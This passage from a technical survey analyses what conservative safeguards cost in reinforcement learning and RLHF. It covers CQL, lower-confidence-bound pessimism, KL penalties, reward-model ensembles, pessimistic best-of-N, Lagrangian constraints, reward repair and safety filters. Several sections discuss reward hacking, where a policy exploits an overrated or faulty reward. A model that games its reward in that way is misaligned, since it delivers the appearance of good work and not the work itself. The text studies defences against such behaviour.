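where $r(a)$ is the true average reward and $b(a)$ is the action's share of the data. The number of observations does not appear in the formula. Averaged over the policy's actions, the underestimate is $\alpha$ times the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the data. As *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, this is zero only if the policy copies the behaviour in the data exactly. Kumar and colleagues prove the general result for sequences of decisions, and show that the policy with the best penalised value maximises its return minus a charge for departing from the data.

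CQL can do harm because it lowers some actions' values more than others, whereas underestimating every action equally would be harmless. In the paper's main version, the $\pi(a)$ in the penalty is proportional to $e^{Q(a)}$. Take two actions with known rewards of 1 and 0, where the better action makes up 10% of the data. At $\alpha=1$, the learned values are −0.77 for the better action and 0.20 for the worse one, so a policy that picks the action with the highest value will be wrong no matter how much data there is. The learned values rank the two actions correctly only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.22, though with equal shares of the data they would do so at any $\alpha$.

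According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers who fix $\alpha$ often set it between 1 and 10. Values in long tasks can be much larger than 1, which makes the same $\alpha$ milder. Still, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* found the expected decline in CQL's performance on two simulated robots as the share of random actions in a mixture of random and expert data rose. The penalty may not explain the whole decline, because more random data also meant a smaller share of expert data to learn from.

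The benefit of the protection is often much larger than this. On data from a mediocre controller for a hopping robot, CQL scored 58.0 and the same type of algorithm without the penalty scored 0.8, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. The penalty made little difference on data from random actions, which cover the possible actions most evenly. CQL scored 35.4, 10.8 and 7.0 on three robots, compared with 30.5, 11.3 and 4.1 without the penalty.

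Kumar and colleagues also trained on small parts of the record of an agent learning Atari games. Their CQL agent for these games adds the penalty to QR-DQN, an established form of Q-learning, so QR-DQN is the baseline:

| Game | QR-DQN, 1% of the data | CQL, 1% | QR-DQN, 10% of the data | CQL, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −13.8 | 19.3 | 15.1 | 18.5 |
| Breakout | 7.9 | 61.1 | 151.2 | 269.3 |
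| Q*bert | 384 | 14,012 | 7,091 | 13,856 |
| Seaquest | 673 | 779 | 2,985 | 3,674 |
| Asterix | 166 | 592 | 189 | 156 |

With ten times as much data, CQL's advantage on Q*bert shrank from a factor of 36 to a factor of 2, and its advantage on Asterix became a small deficit. More data reduces the threat without reducing the penalty's weight when $\alpha$ is fixed.

### Pessimism in proportion to uncertainty

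An agent can instead subtract more where it knows less. It ranks actions by a lower confidence bound,

$$\hat r(a)-\lambda\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n(a)}}$$

where $\hat r(a)$ is the average reward seen so far, $s$ the standard deviation of the rewards, $n(a)$ the number of times the action appears in the data and $\lambda$ the level of pessimism. Because the subtraction shrinks with the square root of the count, 100 times more data cuts it tenfold.

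Let $\lambda=2$ and $s=0.5$. Action A has succeeded in 60% of 2,500 attempts and action B in 70% of 25. Their lower bounds are 0.58 and 0.50, so the agent chooses A. If B's true success rate is 70%, this choice lowers the agent's success rate by 10 percentage points. With 100 times as much data and the same averages, the bounds are 0.598 and 0.68, so the agent chooses B without anyone having to decide that the data are now good enough.

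If all the lower bounds hold, the chosen action is worth at least its own lower bound, which is no smaller than that of the best action. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the agent underestimates the best action, however rarely the other actions appear in the data, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) extends the argument to sequences of decisions, with a penalty that bounds the estimation error at each step.

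The guarantee for pessimism is weak when the best action is rare in the data. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) finds that pessimism does better when the data often contain good actions, but leaves open whether it always beats optimism.

CQL's penalty could in principle fade in the same way, since Kumar and colleagues show that the $\alpha$ needed for their guarantee falls as the visit counts rise. But a robot with a camera hardly ever sees the same image twice, so the algorithm would have to estimate its uncertainty instead of counting visits. Kumar and colleagues report that methods which do this had generally performed poorly offline because they need very accurate estimates. A fixed penalty doesn't need these estimates, but it still affects training when data is plentiful.

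### A floor under the penalised values

The underestimates do further harm when the agent later learns by acting. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) trained agents with CQL on fixed data and then let them continue learning in the environment, where they often got worse at first. Suppose the action an agent has learned is really worth 0.8, but CQL has pushed its estimated value down to 0.1. If the agent tries another action and earns 0.3, it switches to that worse action because 0.3 is higher than 0.1. It returns to the better action only after new experience has corrected the old estimate.

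Their fix, calibrated CQL, is a one-line change that replaces $Q(s,a)$ with $\max(Q(s,a),V_{\text{ref}}(s))$ in the part of the penalty that lowers values. Here $V_{\text{ref}}(s)$ is the value of a reference policy, normally the one that collected the data. The penalty therefore stops lowering a value once it falls below the reference policy's. In the example, if the reference policy is worth 0.5, the trained action keeps a value of about 0.5, and an action worth 0.3 no longer looks attractive.

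Nakamoto and colleagues compared the methods on 11 tasks with simulated robots:

| Method | Average score before acting | Average score after further training |
|---|---|---|
| CQL throughout | 42 | 71 |
| CQL, then no penalty | 42 | 29 |
| Calibrated CQL | 44 | 90 |

In the second row, removing the penalty once the agent could test its actions gave much worse results than leaving it on. This is surprising, because the original threat has mostly gone by then. On three kitchen tasks, agents that had scored 71, 59 and 21 ended with 0, 1 and 6. Setting $\alpha$ to zero restores the baseline objective from then on, but it does not correct the values that CQL has already distorted.

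On data with broad coverage, the floor was almost never active, and calibrated CQL behaved like ordinary CQL. The floor limits how far the penalty can lower the values, but when it is inactive, training still uses the penalised objective rather than the baseline.

### The KL penalty with an exact reward

The KL penalty in RLHF also charges a policy for departing from earlier behaviour. For a fixed prompt, the policy that maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is

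$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To derive it, differentiate the objective with respect to $\pi(y)$. At the optimum, $r(y)-\beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ must be the same for every answer, and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the formula.

The formula contains no term for the quality of the reward model, so the penalty lowers the reward even if the model is perfect. If two answers are equally likely at the start and have true rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy without the penalty always gives the better one. With the penalty, it gives the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\beta})$, which is 0.88 at $\beta=0.5$ and 0.73 at $\beta=1$. The expected reward is the same number, so the premium is 12% or 27%. It is much higher when the starting model rarely gives the better answer:

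| Starting probability of the better answer | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.2$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 88% | 73% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 94% | 45% | 23% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 60% | 7% | 3% |

Lowering $\beta$ would change these figures, but more preference data or longer training would not. The reward lost to the penalty falls very fast as $\beta$ shrinks. With equal starting probabilities, it is roughly $e^{-1/\beta}$, or about one part in 20,000 at $\beta=0.1$. However, only the size of $\beta$ relative to the rewards affects the optimum. A weak penalty that loses almost no reward when rewards are far apart can cancel most of the improvement when a good answer scores only slightly higher than a mediocre one.

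Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, object that the usual penalty applies to the probability of every token and so restricts harmless changes along with harmful ones. They train a reward model with a compressed internal representation, in which answers that exploit the reward lie far from those of the starting model while normal answers from the trained policy stay close. They then penalise distance in that representation, so the policy can reword its answers freely as long as the representation hardly changes. But ordinary answers still incur some penalty because they do not all lie at the centre of the starting model's answers, and a new kind of good answer could look like an outlier.

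### Reward models that disagree

Another common guard is to train several reward models and lower the reward for an answer when their scores for it differ. A developer can use the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. If the models' scores match on every answer, the correction is automatically zero.

Models trained from different random starting points never give exactly the same scores, even if their average is right. With five models whose errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest score is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true one. Using the lowest score does no harm if the spread is the same for every answer, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking. The harm comes when the models' scores vary more for some good answers, such as unusual ones, because taking the lowest score then penalizes those answers more.

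Agreement among reward models is also weak evidence that a score is right, since models trained on the same comparisons can learn the same mistake. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) cites earlier work that found ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, and adds that training several reward models is too expensive for many developers. In the tests of SignCert-PO described earlier, a penalty for ensemble disagreement did worse than plain training in all four summarisation settings.

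### Pessimistic best-of-N

Yu and colleagues measure uncertainty with one reward model instead of several. Their method applies to best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a language model writes $N$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward score. With larger $N$, the system is more likely to find a good answer, but also more likely to find a bad one that the reward model overrates.

One method trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's squared error $u(y)$ is larger on unusual answers, so it serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The method then selects the answer with the highest $\hat r(y)-\lambda\,u(y)$. At $\lambda=0$ this is plain best-of-N.

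The tests used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and up to 512 answers per question. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best $N$, followed by the accuracy at $N=512$:

| Selection rule | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward model and pessimism | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Pessimism alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

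The reward model was most useful on GSM8K with a moderate number of answers, before exploitation began. Even there, the combined rule at its best $N$ scored 3.3 points higher than the reward model at its best $N$, so the test shows no loss in performance from using the combined rule where the reward model was fairly good.

In the last row, choosing the most typical answer without using any reward beat the reward model on all three benchmarks, which suggests that the gain from pessimism may have little to do with caution about rewards. Yu and colleagues explain that on easier problems most answers contain the right number but some ignore the required format, and pessimism filters out the badly formatted ones. A simple format check might have achieved part of the gain. They also found that pessimism alone was slightly too conservative at small $N$.

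If the reward model were exact, plain best-of-N would be the best possible rule, as the paper notes in its theoretical analysis, and pessimism could only make the choice worse. How much worse depends on its weight. In the experiments $\lambda$ is a share, so that 0 means the reward alone and 1 means pessimism alone, and accuracy on GSM8K was highest at 0.8. Suppose the reward is exact, unfamiliarity has nothing to do with quality, and both scores are normally distributed with equal variance. Selection then keeps a fraction

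$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\sqrt{(1-\lambda)^2+\lambda^2}}$$

of what plain best-of-N would gain over a random answer. That is 97% at $\lambda=0.2$ but only 24% at $\lambda=0.8$. The setting that worked best with a flawed reward model would waste three quarters of the gain with a perfect one.

### Limits with an adjustable price

A developer who wants caution only when it is needed can replace the penalty with a constraint. The policy maximises its expected reward $J_R$ as long as its expected cost $J_C$, such as the rate of harmful answers, is no more than a limit $d$. The standard method gives the cost a price $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximises

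$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

while adjusting the price after each measurement of the cost:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. If $\lambda$ starts at zero and the measured cost never exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ stays at zero without intervention. Every gradient step is then identical to the baseline's, which is the strictest sense in which a fix can leave training unchanged.

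When a policy is within the limit but close to it, measurement error can trigger the penalty and change training. Suppose the limit is 10% harmful answers and each measurement uses 100 answers. If 9% of the policy's answers are harmful, nearly 30% of measurements will exceed the limit by chance and raise the penalty, compared with about 1% if only 5% are harmful.

The Lagrange multiplier also overshoots. Suppose the step size $\eta$ is 1, the limit is 0.10, and the cost at successive measurements is 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The multiplier has risen by 0.50 when the cost reaches the limit. If a multiplier of 0.20 is enough to keep the cost there, the policy now gives up reward to push the cost below the limit. With the cost at 0.05, the multiplier takes six more updates to fall to 0.20. A smaller step size reduces the overshoot but leaves the policy above the limit for longer at the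 start. Adding a term that reacts to the current violation, as industrial controllers do, dampens the swings.

A limit that is too tight has a lasting premium. Suppose the unconstrained policy has a cost of 0.10 and a reward of 1, and that lowering the cost to $c$ reduces the reward by $50(0.10-c)^2$:

| Limit | Final price $\lambda$ | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 2 | 0.02 |
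| 0.02 | 8 | 0.32 |

The final Lagrange multiplier measures how much reward the policy would lose if the limit were tightened slightly. If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps growing until the reward has almost no effect on training. This can happen even when nothing is unsafe. If the cost model wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and the limit is 2%, the policy has to learn to avoid harmless subjects.

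Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) applies this method to chatbots. Annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and developers train a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. The policy then maximises the reward under a limit on the average cost. The method updates the logarithm of $\lambda$, the weight on the cost, which keeps $\lambda$ positive. When the policy is within the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero without reaching it, so the method approaches the baseline but never matches it exactly. A limit on the average also permits individual harmful answers, unlike a filter that checks each action.

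In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) limited the proxy rewards themselves. They combined several reward models for dialogue, each of which tracked quality only up to a certain score, and used multipliers to stop the policy from pushing a score past that point. A reward model that was reliable at every score would need no limit. But developers have to find these points using a better measure of quality, and a limit set too low would stop real improvement.

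The KL penalty can also be written as a constraint, with a limit on the divergence and $\beta$ as the Lagrange multiplier. In the example with two equally likely answers, a policy that always gives the better one has a divergence of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Any limit above that leaves the optimum unchanged, whereas a fixed $\beta$ always shifts it. If the better answer starts with a probability of 1%, the limit has to be at least $\log 100$, or about 4.6, to leave the optimum unchanged.

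Kumar and colleagues adjust CQL's $\alpha$ with a multiplier in their robot experiments. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, $\alpha$ then depends on the gap between the values of actions outside the data and those of actions in the data. The penalty can fade when the gap is small, but a large gap is not always an error. When the data come from a poor policy, better actions should have much higher values, and the multiplier will treat this improvement as a violation.

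### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Potential-based shaping, introduced earlier, never moves the optimal policy. A developer chooses a function $\Phi$ that scores situations, such as minus the distance to a goal, and adds to each step's reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When these terms are added up over an episode with the usual discounting, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, as long as the potential of the final situation is zero. The starting situation $s_0$ is not the agent's choice, so every policy's return changes by the same amount.

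This prevents a robot from exploiting careless shaping. If the robot earns a bonus for each metre it moves towards the goal and gets no penalty for moving away, it can collect bonuses forever by going in circles.

The same cancellation makes shaping useless against a faulty reward. If the best policy under the faulty reward exploits a bug, it remains the best policy after shaping. In GRPO with one reward per answer and no discounting, shaping has no effect. All answers to a prompt start from the same state, so shaping changes their rewards by the same amount, and GRPO removes that change when it subtracts the group's average.

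A bad potential can still slow learning because, as Wiewiora showed, shaping is equivalent to starting with different value estimates. A potential that is far too high in some situations acts like overestimates that the agent has to unlearn, much as agents trained with CQL had to unlearn their underestimates. Unlike the potential, though, CQL's penalty on untried actions has a lasting effect on the optimum.

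### Learned repairs to a proxy reward

If the reward itself is wrong, a fix has to change which policy is optimal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) adds a learned correction $g$ to a human-written reward. The method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), starts with $g=0$. It trains a policy on the current reward, collects human comparisons between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, fits $g$ to all the comparisons so far, and repeats.

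The loss for $g$ has three parts. The first is the usual preference loss for the corrected reward. The second penalises $g^2$ on pairs that the original proxy ranks correctly, which keeps the correction near zero where there is no sign of a fault. The third applies to pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly and penalises $g^2$ only on the behaviour people preferred, so the method tends to lower the reward of the bad behaviour instead of raising that of the good. This suits proxies that never give less than the true reward. The weights on the second and third parts shrink over time, in case that assumption about the proxy is false.

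If the proxy is exactly right, $g$ should stay close to zero but not exactly at zero, partly because people's choices vary by chance. When 90% of people prefer one of two behaviours, one comparison in ten contradicts a correct proxy, and the method treats that pair as misranked. The preference loss also depends on the scale of the reward. A proxy equal to twice the true reward has the same best policy, but it implies stronger preferences than people show, so the loss pushes $g$ to shrink it. With enough comparisons, these effects need not change the best policy, but they might early in training. All the main tests start from proxies known to cause reward hacking, so they measure how well the method protects against it, not how the method affects training when the proxy is correct.

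Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR in cases that break its assumption that the proxy is too generous. In a game where an agent waters tomatoes, they gave the proxy a negative reward for visiting some of the tomatoes. PBRR still came close to the best possible result and beat the other ways of repairing a reward, but it needed more comparisons than it did before the change. In traffic control, they removed the reward for speed, and PBRR repaired the proxy after a single round of comparisons. In glucose monitoring, the original proxy already broke the assumption because it penalised good but expensive treatment, and PBRR did better than all the methods it was compared with.

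A fourth test, on pandemic policy, is less informative. The proxy's penalty for critical cases was one-twentieth of the true one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this proxy pessimistic, but a smaller penalty makes the reward higher, so by their own definition the proxy overestimates the reward and the assumption holds.

Leaving the proxy uncorrected when it looks right can itself cause a failure. In one small example in the paper, the first correction leads the policy to an action that people prefer to the reference policy's. The proxy agrees with them, so the correction stops, although a third action would have been better. For the version used in the main experiments, the paper proves only that once the policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy, and the proof assumes noiseless judgements of a particular kind. If the true return is a linear function of known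 features, a variant that explores more widely when necessary is also guaranteed a total shortfall from the best policy that grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of rounds, so its average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

PBRR also depends on the proxy containing some useful information. When the researchers replaced the proxy with a randomly initialised network in the tomato game, the method did not reach near-optimal performance, and they recommend learning the reward from scratch in such cases. Slightly noisier human judgements made no difference, but performance fell when the researchers doubled the noise parameter, which turns a comparison that people get right 90% of the time into one they get right 75% of the time.

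## Safety filters that override only unsafe actions

Penalties and Lagrangian constraints change the training objective, and the policy may still do something dangerous while it learns. A safety filter leaves the reward unchanged, checks each action just before the agent carries it out, and replaces only the unsafe ones. Engineers use such filters mainly for robots, vehicles and power equipment, where even one failure may be unacceptable.

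### The least restrictive filter

A filter that waits until the last moment before a failure usually acts too late. For example, a car moving at 12 metres per second needs 14.4 metres to stop if its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second each second. If it is 10 metres from a wall, braking can no longer prevent a crash. The filter therefore has to keep the car in states from which it can still avoid a crash. If the car can only brake, these are the states in which the square of its speed is at most ten times its distance from the wall.

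Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define the ideal filter in these terms. The designer first lists the failure states. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states from which some way of acting avoids failure forever. An action is safe in state $s$ if every state it could lead to lies in $\Omega^*$. A perfect, or least restrictive, filter $\phi$ turns a proposed action $a$ into an executed action $\phi(s,a)$ and meets two conditions:

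- $\phi(s,a)$ is safe, whatever $a$ is.
- If $a$ is already safe, $\phi(s,a)=a$.

The filter's neutral setting is an empty list of failure states, which makes every action safe, so the filter never intervenes. Even without that setting, it does nothing when failure is possible but the policy avoids it. Unlike Anscombe's rejection rule, a perfect filter has no false alarms.

### Why training inside the filter need not lower the return

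Suppose a robot can earn 10 points by taking a short route through a danger zone or 8 points by taking a longer, safe one. The filter stops the robot at the edge of the zone, where it earns nothing. A policy trained without the filter heads for the short route, so it scores 0 once someone adds the filter. A policy trained with the filter learns to take the long route because the short one earns nothing, and it scores 8, the most any safe policy can earn.

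Oh and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If an agent trains with a perfect filter and keeps it in deployment, its return can come as close as desired to that of the best policy that never fails. The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. The best achievable value of a state then satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big\{r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s')\big]\Big\}$$

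where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ is the state that follows the executed action. As $a$ runs through all possible actions, $\phi(s,a)$ runs through exactly the safe ones, because the filter never outputs an unsafe action and outputs every safe action that the agent proposes. The maximum is therefore the same as a maximum over safe actions, which gives the equation for the best safe policy. With $\gamma$ below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the two best values agree in every state of $\Omega^*$.

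The theorem assumes that every training episode starts in $\Omega^*$, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment, the reward and the filter do not change over time. The learning algorithm must also converge on ordinary problems of this kind and still explore enough with the filter in place. The result concerns the policy that training eventually reaches and gives no bound on how long training takes.

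The theorem also holds only if $\Omega^*$ contains at least one state. This condition is stronger than it looks because a safe action must have no chance of leading to failure. If gusts of wind follow a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, any action might end in a crash and no state is safe. The designer therefore has to assume a maximum disturbance.

If a filter is stricter than necessary, the same equation gives the best policy that uses only the actions the filter allows. The filter's premium is then the gap between that policy and the best safe policy.

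The theorem does not guarantee that the policy is safe without the filter. An agent may keep proposing unsafe actions if the filter's replacements earn a good reward, so removing the filter after training could be dangerous. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots to compete against opponents, therefore pairs each policy with the same filter in training and deployment. Because the overrides occur during training, the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary ones.

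*FAITH* (2026) also trains a policy through a filter and adds no safety term to the task reward, but its filter keeps learning during training. Because the filter stays fixed only within each policy update, the environment the policy experiences changes over time, which the theorem of Oh and colleagues does not allow.

### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with hazards. In the Goal task, a two-wheeled car had to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive around a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall. They ran each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

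Exact methods for computing $\Omega^*$ become impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions, and the car's observations have at least 40. Oh and colleagues therefore trained a fallback policy to avoid hazards and a network to estimate how safe each state is, and built two approximate filters from them. The learned filter switches to the fallback policy when the estimated safety falls below a threshold. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car can stop safely.

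The filtered policies learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The two comparison methods were unfiltered SAC, with episodes that ended as soon as the car violated a safety rule, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits expected violations.

| Method | Violations during training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout filter | None on either task | Same as SAC | Highest |
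| Learned filter | Some, but fewer than SAC and CPO | Same as SAC | Similar to SAC |
| SAC | Second most on Goal, most on Circle | Same as the filters | Below the rollout filter |
| CPO | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Much lower | Very low |

With more training, CPO caught up with the other methods on Goal, and with SAC and the learned filter on Circle. The agent also learned much faster on Circle with the rollout filter than with the other methods. Driving fast near the wall often ends in a violation, and Oh and colleagues suggest that blocking those actions gave the agent more useful experience.

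These results do not directly measure how much return the filter gives up when the wall is harmless, because SAC also learned to avoid the hazards. Its episodes ended at the first violation, which cut off all later reward. A direct test would let the car cross the wall without consequences. Goal comes closer to such a test, since the shortest path often avoids the hazards anyway, and the filters made almost no difference to the return there.

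The filters also had advantages that the comparison does not account for. The fallback policy was first trained in simulation for two million steps, 13 to 20 times as long as the task policies, and the violation counts exclude this training. Oh and colleagues chose the learned filter's threshold by trying several values and comparing returns and violations. They write that all methods had the same model capacity, but their appendix lists layers of 64 units for CPO and 256 for the other methods.

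### Control barrier functions

Many engineers build filters from a control barrier function, which can give a formal guarantee without computing the whole of $\Omega^*$. Let $h(x)$ be a safety margin that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The filter requires

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -a\,h(x)$$

for some positive number $a$. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it, and at the boundary it may not shrink at all. At every instant, the filter picks the action $u$ that satisfies this condition and is closest to the intended action $k(x)$:

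$$\min_u\ \|u-k(x)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt}\ge -a\,h(x)$$

This is a quadratic program if the action enters the system's equations linearly, and computers can solve it in real time. Matias and Silvestre (2026), in *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard solution:

$$u=k(x)+\mu\,b,\qquad \mu=\max\left(0,\ -\frac{\dot h_k+a\,h}{\|b\|^2}\right)$$

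Here $b$ is the direction in which changing the action raises the margin fastest, and $\dot h_k$ is the rate at which the margin would change under the intended action. The number $\mu$ is a Lagrange multiplier, like the one in constrained training, but the filter recomputes it at every instant, so past violations can't keep it too high. It is exactly zero whenever the intended action already meets the condition.

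The simplest example is a robot on a line that sets its own speed, so $x'=u$. It must not pass $x=1$, and its intended speed is 1. With $h=1-x$, the margin shrinks at rate $u$, so the filter allows

$$u\le a\,(1-x)$$

At $a=1$, this limit falls below 1 as soon as the robot passes $x=0$. At $a=5$, it does so only at $x=0.8$. A perfect filter would let the robot go at full speed all the way to $x=1$. Starting from $x=0$, the results are:

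| Filter | Intervenes from | Time to reach 0.9 | Time to reach 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| $a=1$ | 0 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| $a=5$ | 0.8 | 0.94 | 1.40 |
| Least restrictive | 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Suppose the robot only has to go to 0.9 and stop. It wouldn't cross the limit even without the filter, so the threat is absent, but the filter still makes the trip take 156% longer at $a=1$ and 4% longer at $a=5$. At $a=10$ or more, the filter doesn't affect the trip.

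A large $a$ is risky if the controller updates too slowly. If it updates every 0.1 time units and $a=20$, the filter allows speeds up to 1.2 at $x=0.94$. The robot therefore keeps its intended speed of 1, moves 0.1 before the next check and ends up at 1.04. At this update rate, the guarantee holds only up to $a=10$. Slower updates would require a smaller $a$, which makes the filter intervene earlier.

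In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) varied a parameter that plays the same role as $a$. In a simulation of a blimp flying between obstacles, a value of 0.75 produced a long, winding route, while a value of 4 let the blimp pass close to the obstacles.

Intervening later does not always reduce the total cost, though. In another simulation, the filter had to ensure that a rocket could still reach its landing pad in time. The total cost fell steeply as the parameter rose to about 1, then increased slightly. At high values, the rocket's ordinary controller brought it to the edge of the region from which it could still land, where staying on course took a lot of thrust. The filter made the smallest possible change at each moment, but this did not minimise the total cost of the flight.

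### How minimal changes can disrupt a controller

A filter that acts only at the boundary can make a system switch rapidly between two controllers, which is called chattering. In the simplest version, a safety controller takes over at the boundary and typically applies full force to get away from danger. Once the system has moved off the boundary, the ordinary controller resumes and may steer it straight back. Chattering can waste energy and make a robot's movements jerky.

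Borquez and colleagues reduced jerkiness by choosing the safe action closest to the intended one, or by intervening gradually before the safety boundary. The two filters that waited until the boundary let a simulated blimp clip obstacles slightly, because a computer checks the state only at intervals and on a finite grid. For tests on a real wheeled robot, they made these two filters switch a little early. A least restrictive filter may therefore need a safety margin in practice, which would make it override a few safe actions as well.

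A filter can also make a robot stop in the wrong place. Suppose a robot on a flat floor heads for the origin with velocity $(-x_1,-x_2)$, and a round obstacle of radius 1 has its centre at $(3,0)$. If the robot reaches $(4,0)$, on the side of the obstacle farthest from the origin, its intended velocity is $(-4,0)$, which points straight into the obstacle. The closest velocity the filter allows is zero, so the robot stays there forever.

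With this controller, the problem rarely matters, because a robot slightly to one side slides around the obstacle. If the controller instead corrects sideways errors five times as strongly, with velocity $(-x_1,-5x_2)$, it pulls a slightly off-centre robot back towards $(4,0)$, and robots from a whole region behind the obstacle get stuck there. In this layout, this happens when the sideways correction is more than four times as strong as the forward one. Without the obstacle and the filter, either controller would bring the robot to the origin from anywhere.

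In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that these unwanted resting points always lie on the boundary of the safe set and do not depend on the choice of $a$, so making the filter intervene later doesn't remove them. They also show that, under mild conditions, a single obstacle on a plane produces exactly one more unstable point than stable points. The example fits this pattern, with one unstable point under the first controller and one stable and two unstable points under the second. In other examples, the filtered system circles an obstacle's surface forever or drifts away without limit, though the original controller would have brought it to its target.

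These failures occur when someone adds a filter to a controller designed without it, so they do not contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues. An agent that trains with the filter can get stuck during training and learn to go around.

In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) apply a similar remedy to linear controllers by tuning the controller and the filter together. In a simulated area with five elliptical obstacles, the original system had four unwanted resting points, three of them stable. After tuning, only unstable ones remained, and the robot reached its target from every sampled starting point. With a single round obstacle, this type of controller and filter always has at least one unstable resting point.

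### Guaranteeing an untouched operating region

Manufacturers are often reluctant to add a filter to a controller that already works. Schneeberger, Mastellone and Dörfler (2024) explain in *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* that companies spend considerable time and money tuning and testing their controllers, and that industrial standards often require certified behaviour to stay the same in normal operation. An ordinary filter might change that behaviour even when nothing is wrong.

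The design guarantees that the filter never changes the existing controller's actions within a chosen *nominal region*. This region lies inside a larger safe set, and the existing controller must keep the system in the region once it is there. If a disturbance pushes the system out, the filter keeps it in the safe set and brings it back to the nominal region in finite time.

The filter still solves a quadratic program, but its constraints loosen or tighten depending on the state. Inside the nominal region, they are loose enough that the existing controller's action satisfies all of them. The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the controller's, so in this region it returns the controller's action exactly.

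Outside the nominal region, the filter can be more intrusive than an ordinary one because it has to return the system to that region as well as keep it safe. A larger nominal region preserves more of the existing behaviour but leaves less room to correct the system smoothly before it reaches the safety limit.

Schneeberger and colleagues demonstrated the design on a simulated power converter, which must keep its voltage and current within limits. Computing the regions took about six minutes with three state variables, and about 80 minutes when a fourth was added to cover different target currents. The method requires a polynomial model of the system, and the researchers leave the method's robustness to errors in the description of the existing controller for future work.

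Mestres and colleagues describe a case in which the filter is inactive throughout the safe set. Engineers often prove that a controller is stable by finding a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that the controller always reduces. If the safe set consists of all states where this quantity is below some level, the controller never pushes the system out. The filter never has to act, so it doesn't affect performance, but it also adds no protection as long as the model is accurate.

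### When the failure set is too large

The theorem of Oh and colleagues compares a filtered agent with the best policy that avoids the *stated* failure set, but it does not show that this set is correct. In the earlier example, the robot earned 8 points on the long route instead of 10 on the short one. If the danger zone turns out to be harmless, the robot still loses 2 points, or 20%, on every trip, even with a perfect filter. The theorem still holds and training works as intended, but more training will not reduce this loss.

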